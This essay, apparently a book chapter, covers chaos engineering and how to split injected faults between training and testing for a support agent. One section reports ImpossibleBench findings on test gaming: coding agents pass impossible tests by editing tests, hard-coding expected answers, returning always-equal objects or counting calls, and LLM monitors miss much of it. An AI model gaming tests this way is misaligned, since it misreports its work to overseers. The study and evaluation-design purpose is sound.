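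*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that Chaos Monkey was meant to encourage Netflix engineers to design services that survive the loss of a server, and that all of them now do so "as a matter of course". The claim comes from Netflix's own chaos team, which gives no count of services or outages to support it. It is plausible, though, because engineers can hardly ignore a fault that may occur on any working day. The effect also extends to services the tool has never tested, because engineers write new ones expecting Chaos Monkey.

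The owners of a service could change the odds of an injected shutdown or opt out altogether, much as an agent might learn to avoid a faulty tool.

### From one server to a whole region

Amazon, whose cloud Netflix uses, groups its data centres into availability zones and its zones into regions. A company that is ready to lose a server may not be ready to lose a zone. *FYI Netflix is down* (Graydon, 2012), a message to a mailing list for network operators, quotes an earlier Netflix post-mortem. Netflix ran Chaos Monkey to get its teams used to constant failure, but it did not simulate the loss of a zone, "and therefore we haven't engineered our systems" to handle one automatically. In the notation used for agents, the loss of a zone had a share of zero in q. The lack of simulation may not have caused the gap in the design, since a team could skip both because they are expensive.

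Netflix built a tool called Chaos Gorilla to simulate the loss of a zone. On 29 June 2012, a real zone failed during a storm, and Netflix had an outage of about three hours that affected members in the Americas. Orzell and Tseitlin (2012), in *Lessons Netflix Learned From The AWS Storm*, point out that earlier zone outages had little effect on the company. Microsoft's *A Summary of the Amazon Web Services June 29 Outage* lists two causes. Amazon's control plane, the system through which customers manage their servers, had problems, and Netflix's method of spreading requests across servers caused gridlock among its internal services. Losing a zone and part of Amazon's control plane together is a harder fault than the loss of a zone that Chaos Gorilla was built to simulate.

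Netflix did better that October, when Amazon had another failure. *Post-mortem of October 22,2012 AWS degradation* (Edberg and Tseitlin, 2012) reports that the company came through it quite well. It also reports that after each outage, Netflix engineers ask how they could have lessened the impact or noticed the problem sooner, then try to solve "classes of problems instead of just the most recent problem". This deliberately guards against overfitting. An engineer can generalise in this way because she knows why she is writing the handler, whereas a training update only strengthens whatever preceded a high reward.

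The next gap in Netflix's testing was regional failure. On Christmas Eve 2012, a fault in the load balancers that distribute incoming requests in one Amazon region caused a significant Netflix outage. Netflix's largest drill, Chaos Kong, now simulates the loss of a whole region, and by 2017 engineers ran it once a month. They can't switch off an Amazon region, so they treat one as failed, redirect its requests to other regions and check that the number of stream starts holds steady.

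A real outage tested this preparation on 20 September 2015, when a fault in DynamoDB, an Amazon database, spread to more than 20 other Amazon services in one region. Some of the internet's biggest sites were intermittently unavailable over six to eight hours. Netflix (2015) reported only a brief problem and credited the Chaos Kong exercises. According to TechRepublic's *AWS outage*, Netflix quickly moved its traffic out of the affected region.

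This is the best evidence that the drills carried over to a new kind of fault, because they had simulated a missing region and the real fault was a failing database. But engineers responded the way they had rehearsed every time, so the episode is weak evidence about failures that need a different response. Netflix had also paid for spare capacity in other regions, and nobody knows how it would have fared with that capacity but without the drills.

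### Google's planned outages

Engineers also adapt when failures are rare. Chubby is Google's lock service, which programs on different machines use to agree on, for example, which of them is in charge. Its global version failed so rarely that teams began to build services that couldn't work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often visibly to users. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable systems, gives the general rule that users build on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised.

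Google's remedy was to take Chubby down on purpose. If real failures haven't brought Chubby down to its availability target in a given quarter, the team that runs it causes a controlled outage. A target of 99.95%, for example, allows about 65 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter, so if real failures have taken up only 5 minutes, the team can add an outage of up to an hour. Any team that has recently come to depend on Chubby then discovers the dependency while it is still easy to remove.

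Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, describe a similar exercise at Google with servers meant only for testing. The support team didn't have to consider repairing the servers until they had been down for 48 hours. Experimental services came to depend on them anyway, some became critical, and a few hours of downtime caused "widespread consternation". Once a quarter, the owners now send a warning and then block nearly all traffic through the servers for several hours, or until a major problem appears. Afterwards they get a list of the services that shouldn't be using the servers and help the responsible teams move them.

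Like the models trained only on successful tool calls, these teams had learned from experience that almost never included one particular fault. A planned outage gives engineers experience with that fault, as a fault injector does for an agent.

A team that gets a warning could prepare just for the announced afternoon, perhaps by arranging a temporary workaround. Google's exercise leaves less room for this than most because it produces a list of dependencies to remove rather than a score to raise. A service that no longer uses the test servers is safe from all their failures, announced or not. Comparing real Chubby outages before and after the policy began would test it better, since finding dependencies doesn't show that teams stopped creating them.

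### The pesticide paradox

Programmers had noticed long before chaos engineering that tests find fewer bugs the more they are reused. Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox in his textbook *Software Testing Techniques* (1990). A pesticide kills the insects that are vulnerable to it and leaves the others, and a method for finding bugs likewise leaves behind the subtler bugs that it can't find.

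The paradox can occur without anyone writing code to fit the tests, though it can resemble overfitting because in both cases the program passes every test while bugs remain. Suppose the refund program has 40 bugs and the engineer's tests expose 30 of them. If she fixes all 30 properly, her tests find nothing more and the program is much better, with 10 bugs left. If she instead adds code that recognises each failing test and returns the expected answer, her tests also find nothing, but all 40 bugs are still there for customers.

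A new set of tests can distinguish the two. Suppose a colleague writes tests that expose half of the program's bugs, regardless of which ones the engineer's tests could find.

| State of the program | Bugs the old tests find | Bugs the fresh tests find |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 30 | 20 |
| After proper repairs | 0 | 5 |
| After code that recognises the old tests | 0 | 20 |

Old tests also remain useful despite the paradox. Once every Netflix service could survive the loss of a server, Chaos Monkey presumably found few new weaknesses, but it still guarded against old ones coming back. Basiri and colleagues want such experiments to run continuously because Netflix engineers change code and settings hundreds of times a day, and each change makes past results a little less trustworthy.

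A version of the paradox also occurs in fault training. An agent that handles every fault the injector produces stops learning from them, whether it has learned to recover or only picked up a shortcut. Testing it on faults it hasn't practised is the only way to tell which.

### Repairing programs automatically

Software that a program writes or edits to pass tests is an intermediate case between software written by an engineer and a trained agent. Automated program repair is an early example. A repair tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, makes small changes to the program, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in it. It keeps the variants that do better on the tests, then combines and changes them further until one passes every test.

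Such a search doesn't take the program's purpose into account. If the refund program crashes after a failed look-up and the tests check only that it doesn't crash, deleting the refund step counts as a successful repair.

Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). Earlier evaluations had judged repairs with the same tests that the tools had used to make them. This study used small programs written by students in an introductory course, each with two independent sets of tests. GenProg and a second tool repaired the programs using one set, and the researchers judged the results with the other. The repairs were unlikely to raise the share of tests in the second set that a program passed. If the program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it. Repairs were better when the tests used to make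 them covered more of the program.

They also compared the tools with the students. The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than the students. This is some of the most direct evidence that people adapt to their tests much as an optimiser does, but the students were beginners with a set of tests to satisfy. Experienced engineers who are responsible for a live service may behave differently.

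### Coding agents and impossible tests

Coding agents, language models that edit programs and run tests on them, can write better repairs than GenProg and also find better tricks for passing tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents resort to such tricks by giving them tests that no correct program could pass. They adapted tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects. In the "one-off" version of each task, they changed one expected answer so that, for example, a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it.

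The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed. Their instructions were to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A pass therefore meant the agent had broken its instructions. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues also checked that both the original correct repair and an empty one failed the altered tests, and they discarded the 8.8% of one-off and 3.4% of conflicting alterations that did not meet this condition.

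OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off algorithm problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the results depended on what the agents had been told:

| Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, as described above | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser | 66% | Not reported | 55% |
| Strict, with a way to flag the task for a human and end it | 9% | 12% | Much smaller fall |

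The wording of the instructions mattered even more on the conflicting algorithm problems, where GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. Flagging a task is a form of escalation, and the two OpenAI models mostly did so when it ended the task immediately.

The agents passed by editing the tests, by writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, by returning an object that compared as equal to anything, or by counting a test's calls to the function and changing the answer on the second call. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests more than 79% of the time.

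Given the instructions, it is fair to count all of these as cheating, but they aren't equally harmful. An agent that corrects a wrong test may leave behind a correct program, while one that recognises the test leaves a program that is wrong in a way designed to escape notice. The rates come from tasks that can't be passed honestly, so they don't show how often the same agents would game a test they could pass honestly. They also describe models from 2025. The newer Claude models in the study cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, although across all the models, more capable ones generally cheated more.

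The results apply directly to fault tests. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to make the refund program pass a test in which the look-up times out and the customer should still get $60. The agent could write a retry, or it could hard-code a $60 refund for that order number. The learner here is the program, which gets its feedback from the tests, and not the coding agent, whose weights don't change while it works.

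Averaged over all the models, letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

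### How the learners compare

Engineers, repair tools, coding agents and reinforcement learning agents all change a system in response to its test results, but they differ greatly in how quickly they do so and in what they leave behind.

| What adapts | What makes the changes | Rounds of feedback | Where the change can be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix's live service | Engineers | 12 region drills a year | Code and designs |
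| Services that misuse Google's test servers | Engineers | 4 planned outages a year | Code and a list of dependencies |
| A student's program | Repair tool | Many variants for each bug | Code |
| A program in the impossible tasks | Coding agent | Up to 10 submissions per task | Code |
| The shop's support agent | Reinforcement learning | Thousands of attempts | Weights |

The number of rounds matters because each result gives the system another chance to fit the test. Twelve monthly drills that each end in a pass or a fail can lead a team to at most 2^12, or 4,096, different designs, by the counting argument that Dwork and colleagues applied to reused test data. For a learning agent with 10,000 training attempts, the number is 2^10,000, which in practice is no limit. The count understates how much the engineers can adapt, because they also see logs and graphs, but correcting for this would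 not close the gap.

Engineers also learn from real outages, which can involve faults that no drill included. At Netflix, for example, the developers who write a service are on call for it. An agent's reward comes only from the faults in its training mix, unless someone adds failures from the field. Feedback from the field can mislead, though. After years of good service from Chubby, Google's engineers learned to ignore a fault that was rare but still possible.

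These are all differences of degree. A team that ran the same drill every hour and rewarded its engineers for passing would probably end up with software as overfitted as any agent. Whether someone can read the change is closer to a difference in kind. A reviewer can find the line in the refund program that pays $60 for one particular order and reject it without running a test, but a training update leaves no such line to find.

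Readable code helps only if the reviewer notices the cheating. Zhong and colleagues asked language models to look for cheating in the agents' transcripts, and these monitors caught 86–89% of it on the short algorithm problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. If the shop lets a coding agent maintain its refund program and nobody reads the changes closely, the program's passes on tests the coding agent could see deserve about as much trust as a trained agent's passes on its training faults.

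## How can faults be divided between training and testing?

An agent's passes on faults it has practised are weak evidence, so the shop has to set some faults aside before training begins. To catch an agent that relies on a particular feature of the faults, the shop has to put every episode with that feature on one side of the split, for example by keeping all timeouts worded "deadline exceeded" out of training. If the shop instead generated 10,000 fault episodes, shuffled them and kept 2,000 for the test, the two groups would have different customers but the same types of fault, with the same error messages, at the same points in the task and lasting the same number of calls. An agent that relied on any of these features would still pass.

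### What to keep apart

| Kept out of training | Example | What a lower score on it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Exchanging a kettle | The agent learned particular orders or refunds |
| Wording | "Deadline exceeded" instead of "request timed out" | It responds to certain phrases |
| Timing | A fault at the fifth call instead of the first | It expects faults at a certain point |
| Duration | A look-up that recovers on the fourth call instead of the second | It learned when the injector stops |
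| Type | Rejected credentials | Its recoveries don't extend to this fault |
| Class | Every fault without an error message | It learned to handle only announced faults |

A tester should change one feature at a time. If the wording and the duration both change and the score falls, nobody can tell which change caused the drop. Chen and colleagues' main test covered only the first row.

The shop can borrow timing and duration patterns from AgentChaos, a fault injector that Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026. It can make one call fail, every call fail, 30% of calls fail, or the first three calls fail before the service recovers. The shop could train on single failures and the 30% rate, and keep the three-failure pattern for testing.

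The damage a fault does can depend heavily on where it occurs. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed a single model call by one second. This lengthened the whole run by about one second in a demonstration with two agents, but by an average of 48 seconds in ChatDev, where many agents write software together. The median increase in ChatDev was only 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average, and some of the slowdown may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, testing a delay in a short task does not reliably show how it would affect a long one.

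Splitting by fault type requires some judgement about which types are different. A locked database and a dropped connection, for example, call for the same retry. Holding out a whole class of faults is a harder test, especially if it is the class without error messages. In the tests by Mazumder and Lia, agents passed on average 8.6 to 10 of the ten scenarios for each fault type when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data.

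### A set for choosing and a sealed set

The shop needs two sets of held-out faults. It uses the selection set during development, to choose between checkpoints or decide whether to raise a penalty. It opens the sealed set once, after it has frozen the agent it intends to release. If the result leads to more training, the sealed set has become a selection set, and the shop needs new sealed faults. Its incident log is a good source, because real failures will include some that nobody thought to put in the injector.

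Whoever writes the sealed faults should know as little as possible about the training. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), Panthi and Abdelfattah tested a method for catching silent tool failures. The person who wrote one set of faults saw a published list of failure classes and the tools' data format, but not the kinds of rule that the method checks. The shop could likewise have a colleague write the sealed faults from the tools' documentation, without showing her the injector.

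A file marked "held-out" doesn't stay unseen because of its label. Sachin Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, points this out about his own experiments. He reused six tasks whose files still carried that label, and he counts the second study as evidence about familiar tasks. (He is not the Gupta who wrote *ReliabilityBench*.)

### A design with nine fault types

Suppose the shop has nine types of fault and trains on six. The result could depend heavily on which three it holds out, so it should train three agents and hold out each type from exactly one of them. The nine types that Kaynar and colleagues injected would suit this design. Three are transient and clear on a retry half the time, and six are persistent, so the same call always fails. Each agent can therefore have one transient and two persistent types held out. The percentages below show how often Kaynar and colleagues' four models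 reached the right answer without any fault training.

| Rotation | Transient fault held out | Persistent faults held out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timeout (60.0%) | Permission denied (6.6%), malformed output (55.6%) | 40.7% |
| 2 | Network error (58.3%) | Rejected credentials (33.3%), partial data (39.5%) | 43.7% |
| 3 | Locked database (55.3%) | Resource not found (58.6%), failed script (55.6%) | 56.5% |

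Before any training, a team that held out only the last three would score 16 points higher than a team that held out the first three. Rotating which faults are held out averages out this difference. The difference also means that an agent's score on unseen faults is informative only when compared with another agent's score on the same faults.

The comparison needs three kinds of agent:

1. The base model, before any of this training.
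2. A model trained on the same tasks for the same number of attempts, with every tool working.
3. A model trained with six types of fault.

The shop tests each fault-trained model on clean tasks, on the six fault types it saw in training and on the three it did not. The base model and the clean-trained model don't depend on the rotation, so the shop can test each once on all nine types. The clean-trained model shows the effect of ordinary practice alone. With the three fault-trained models, that makes five agents. Each test should use new customers, and the shop should score each fault type separately before averaging.

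The shop has to choose checkpoints without using the three unseen fault types. It could use new wordings and longer durations of the six seen types instead. These don't measure how well a checkpoint handles new types, so a shop that cares most about that could use one of the three unseen types for selection and keep the other two for the final test.

The rotation above holds out related faults in different rounds, so it measures how an agent copes with a new fault of a familiar kind. For example, when the agent meets a permission refusal as an unseen fault, it has already practised with rejected credentials. For a harder test, which measures how the agent copes with a new kind of fault, the shop could hold out all three transient faults together, then the two refusals and the missing resource, then the remaining three.

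### Reading the results

The following success rates are invented. They show two possible outcomes of fault training, with 400 runs behind each figure.

| Agent | Clean tasks | Seen faults | Unseen faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Clean-trained | 68% | 33% | 32% |
| Fault-trained, outcome A | 68% | 53% | 35% |
| Fault-trained, outcome B | 67% | 48% | 47% |

In outcome A, fault training added 20 points on seen faults and 3 on unseen ones, compared with the clean-trained model. With 400 runs per figure, each difference is uncertain by about 6 or 7 points either way, so the 3-point gain could be due to chance. The agent has learned to handle six types of fault, but the shop has no good evidence that it would handle a seventh better than an agent without fault training.

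In outcome B, fault training added 15 points on both. This agent has learned something that carries over to faults it never practised.

The agent in outcome B isn't necessarily the better one to release. If a share s of the faults in the field belongs to the six practised types and the rest behave like the unseen ones, agent A gains 20s + 3(1 − s) points and agent B gains 15. Agent B gains more only when s is below about 71%, so a shop whose failures are nearly all timeouts and server errors would do better with A.

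Two checks can change how the shop interprets outcome B. One is to look at the separate scores, because the 15 points may be an average of 45 on one unseen fault type and zero on the other two. The other is to see whether the agent has simply learned to keep trying, as Zhou and colleagues' model did, a habit that does harm when faults don't clear.

The clean column matters because most refunds involve no fault. If 10% of refunds involve one, agent B's 15-point gain on tasks with faults raises its overall score by 1.5 points, and its 1-point loss on clean tasks lowers it by 0.9. A 2-point loss on clean tasks would have lowered it by 1.8, more than the gain.

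### Faults that have no solution

Kaynar and colleagues gave every task another way to reach the answer, so their persistent faults test whether an agent switches to it. The shop also needs episodes in which every route is closed and the only right response is to escalate. Faults without error messages need an extra check, because an agent can't be expected to recover from a false reply unless it can look up something that contradicts it. *SSCBench* leaves out cases where it can't, and the shop should at least count them separately.

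The shop should report separate scores for solvable and unsolvable episodes, because an agent can improve one by sacrificing the other. An agent that always escalates scores 0% on solvable episodes and 100% on unsolvable ones, while an agent that never escalates scores 0% on unsolvable ones, however well it retries.

*AgentFaultBench* contains an example of this trade-off. Sachin Gupta had agents use a private installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, to create an issue and write a report. An agent that tried to finish too early received either a neutral message offering one more turn or advice that listed the unfinished steps and included the instruction "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, agents fully succeeded in 65.7% of runs with the neutral message and 57.4% with the advice.

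In 20 matched pairs, the agent succeeded when it received the neutral message but failed when it received the advice. All 20 involved a rate limit that lasted one or five seconds. Each advised agent stopped calling tools and reported that it couldn't finish. Sachin Gupta cautions that another part of the message may have caused this. A test with only unsolvable episodes would have counted the same behaviour as correct.

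His benchmark also has a condition that withdraws the agent's permission partway through, so the task cannot be completed. He kept those runs in the main score, where every agent fails them whatever it does, although he notes that stopping and reporting the refusal may be the right response. That is a reason to grade such episodes by a different rule. At the support desk, an escalation would be correct if the payments database had no refund, the human queue had a new case, and the agent had not told the customer that her money was coming.

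### Checking what happened

A grader can't rely on the agent's report, because an agent that has misread a fault will misreport the result. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

Asking another model for its general impression of a run is also unreliable. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort 216 runs by kind of failure, such as drifting off the task or inventing a result, and the models agreed on 67%. When they instead compared the final answers with the known correct ones, they agreed on 94%.

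*AgentFaultBench* goes further and inspects GitLab itself. In each task, the agent must read some files, check the existing issues, create exactly one new issue, write a report, leave everything else unchanged and verify the result. The grader scores the final state and then the whole procedure. Of 1,944 planned runs in the main study, 1,879 had known results on both measures. In 318 of these, about 17%, the agent reached the correct final state but failed the full requirements. In 311 of those, it had skipped files it was supposed to read, but could still produce the right text because the prompt supplied it.

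The benchmark therefore tests procedure more than reasoning, but procedure matters for refunds too. An agent that pays the right amount without checking eligibility leaves the same database entry as one that checked, so the shop has to grade the log of tool calls as well as the final state.

In one of Gupta's faults, the tool returns a forged proof that the work has passed its check, although no check took place. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, all 24 runs with this fault ended with the right files, but only one met the full requirements, which include a real check. With the neutral message and an extra turn, 23 did, a difference that a grader looking only at the files would have missed.

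A second checking program, which shares no code with the first, agreed on all 1,879 results. But both programs read the same saved observations, so a mistake in collecting them would affect both, and no human reviewed the labels. Gupta also kept 65 runs with unknown results in the analysis and calculated how much they could change each comparison. The shop should do the same with crashed runs, because leaving them out would make an agent that crashes more often look better than it is.

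### Habits from chaos engineering

Four habits of chaos engineering apply unchanged to a frozen checkpoint.

**A control group without faults.** Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same agent often differ, so a single failed run with an injected fault doesn't show that the fault caused the failure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, paired each of 250 faulty runs with a fault-free run on the same input. They also compared the records to check that the fault had produced its intended effect. For example, a fault meant to trap the agent in a loop had to produce at least three identical calls. When the effect was missing, they repaired the injector instead of dropping the run.

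The shop should write down its hypothesis before anyone opens the sealed set, perhaps that the agent recovers from unseen faults at least 10 points more often than the clean-trained one. *The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a presentation on testing a conversational agent connected to banks, includes a worked example. The hypothesis is that the service stays available when calls to the bank time out, and the test adds five seconds to each call. Under the plan, the test fails if the user sees a timeout and the bank hasn't processed the transaction. AWS, in *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, advises teams to record the acceptable degradation and recovery time for each scenario.

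**A limit on possible harm.** In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), the researchers ran their injectors only on local test services and sent real services only read requests, about one per second. The shop could test refunds against a copy of the payments system, and later cap the amount the agent can pay without human approval.

**Gradual exposure to real traffic.** The shop might give the new agent 1% of its refunds, compare them with the other 99%, and raise the share only if the results hold up. This takes time, because with 1,000 refunds a day the agent would handle only 300 in a month. If a tenth of those involve a fault, it would face 30 faults. Even if it handled all 30 correctly, the rule of three would only put an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate on faults. Any written memory also has to stay frozen during this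 stage.

### Three ready-made harnesses

The shop could also test its agent with faults that other people chose. Three existing harnesses differ in where their faults come from and what they keep the same between runs.

| Harness | Source of the faults | Held constant | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench | Rates and types chosen by hand | Twenty tasks and an automatic check of the final state | Rewording requests lowered success from 96.9% to 88.1% |
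| AgentChaos | A classification of faults in distributed systems | The agent's code, while the model and agent design vary | A pipeline of agents was the most fragile design with all four models |
| MCP-Injector | Problem reports from 1,774 software projects | Tasks, prompts, tools and time limits | The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 |

Aayush Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* is the simplest to use as a regression test, because a program checks the result. The main performance drop it reports came from rewording user requests, which supports keeping some wordings out of training. Its evidence for differences between fault types is weaker. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with only timeouts and 93.75% with only rate limits, a difference of four runs out of 80. The experiments used older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

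AgentChaos injects faults into the replies that an agent receives from its own language model, not into its tools. It replaces the replies with errors, cuts them short or garbles them. It has 65 such faults and requires no changes to the agent's code. The project's own figures on a set of programming problems don't support its page's claim that four agent designs rank the same for robustness whichever model they use. The pipeline design lost between 46 and 49 points with every model, but the other three changed places from one model to the next. For the support desk, AgentChaos would mainly test the software around the model, since a policy can't learn to recover from a reply that never reaches it intact.

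MCP-Injector sits between agents and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, derived its mix of faults from the public discussions of 1,774 projects that build such tools. A language model classified 57,240 discussions by the kind of failure and how long it lasted, and two researchers checked a sample. In this mix, 91.3% of faults are permanent and fewer than 1% are transient.

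This mix is a useful correction to injectors whose faults mostly clear on a retry, but it doesn't reflect how often each kind of fault occurs in the field. Developers seldom report a failure that goes away by itself, and Iannillo and colleagues call their mix a stress profile. Almost none of the faults that fired were transient, so the experiment can't measure how well agents retry.

They ran 25 tasks with two model sizes and three agent frameworks. In the control group, the injector stayed in place but passed every reply through unchanged, so that any difference came from the faults rather than the injector. Under faults, the 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest difference. A language model scored the answers and sometimes gave high marks to ones the agent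 had produced without using any tool. In 55 of the 450 runs set up to inject faults, none was injected.

The injector also adds a label to each altered reply so that logging programs can recognise it. This is sensible for testing, but a trainer would have to hide the label from the agent, which could otherwise learn to respond to it.

None of the three experiments trained an agent. A team that trains with its own fault injector could reserve one of these harnesses for a final test, because other people chose the wording, timing and mix of its faults. If the agent did badly, the team would need to find out why with its own test splits, each changing a single feature.

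### The price of holding faults out

The agent can't practise recovering from a fault that the shop holds out for testing. The effect on refunds depends on how common the fault is. Suppose 10% of refunds involve a fault, the held-out type makes up 5% of those, and practice would raise the agent's recovery rate on it by 20 percentage points. Without that practice, the agent fails to recover on about one more refund in 1,000. The shop might accept that for a rejected login, where failure usually means a needless escalation. But if the refund tool reports success without paying, one case in 1,000 may be too many, and the shop should train on that fault or guard against it in ordinary code.

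After the rotation, the shop can train a final agent on all nine types with the same recipe. This is probably the best agent to release, since it has practised on every type the shop knows about, but the shop then has no unseen type left to test it on. If each of the three rotated agents did well on the types left out of its training, the final agent will probably cope with some new types too. This evidence is weaker than a direct test because it comes from different agents.

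The shop can still test the final agent on new wordings, timings and durations if it kept some out of the last round of training. It can also leave one type of fault out of every round, which allows a direct test on a new type but leaves the agent untrained on it. Otherwise, the first evidence of how the agent handles a new type of fault will come from real customers, which is a strong reason to begin with 1% of them.
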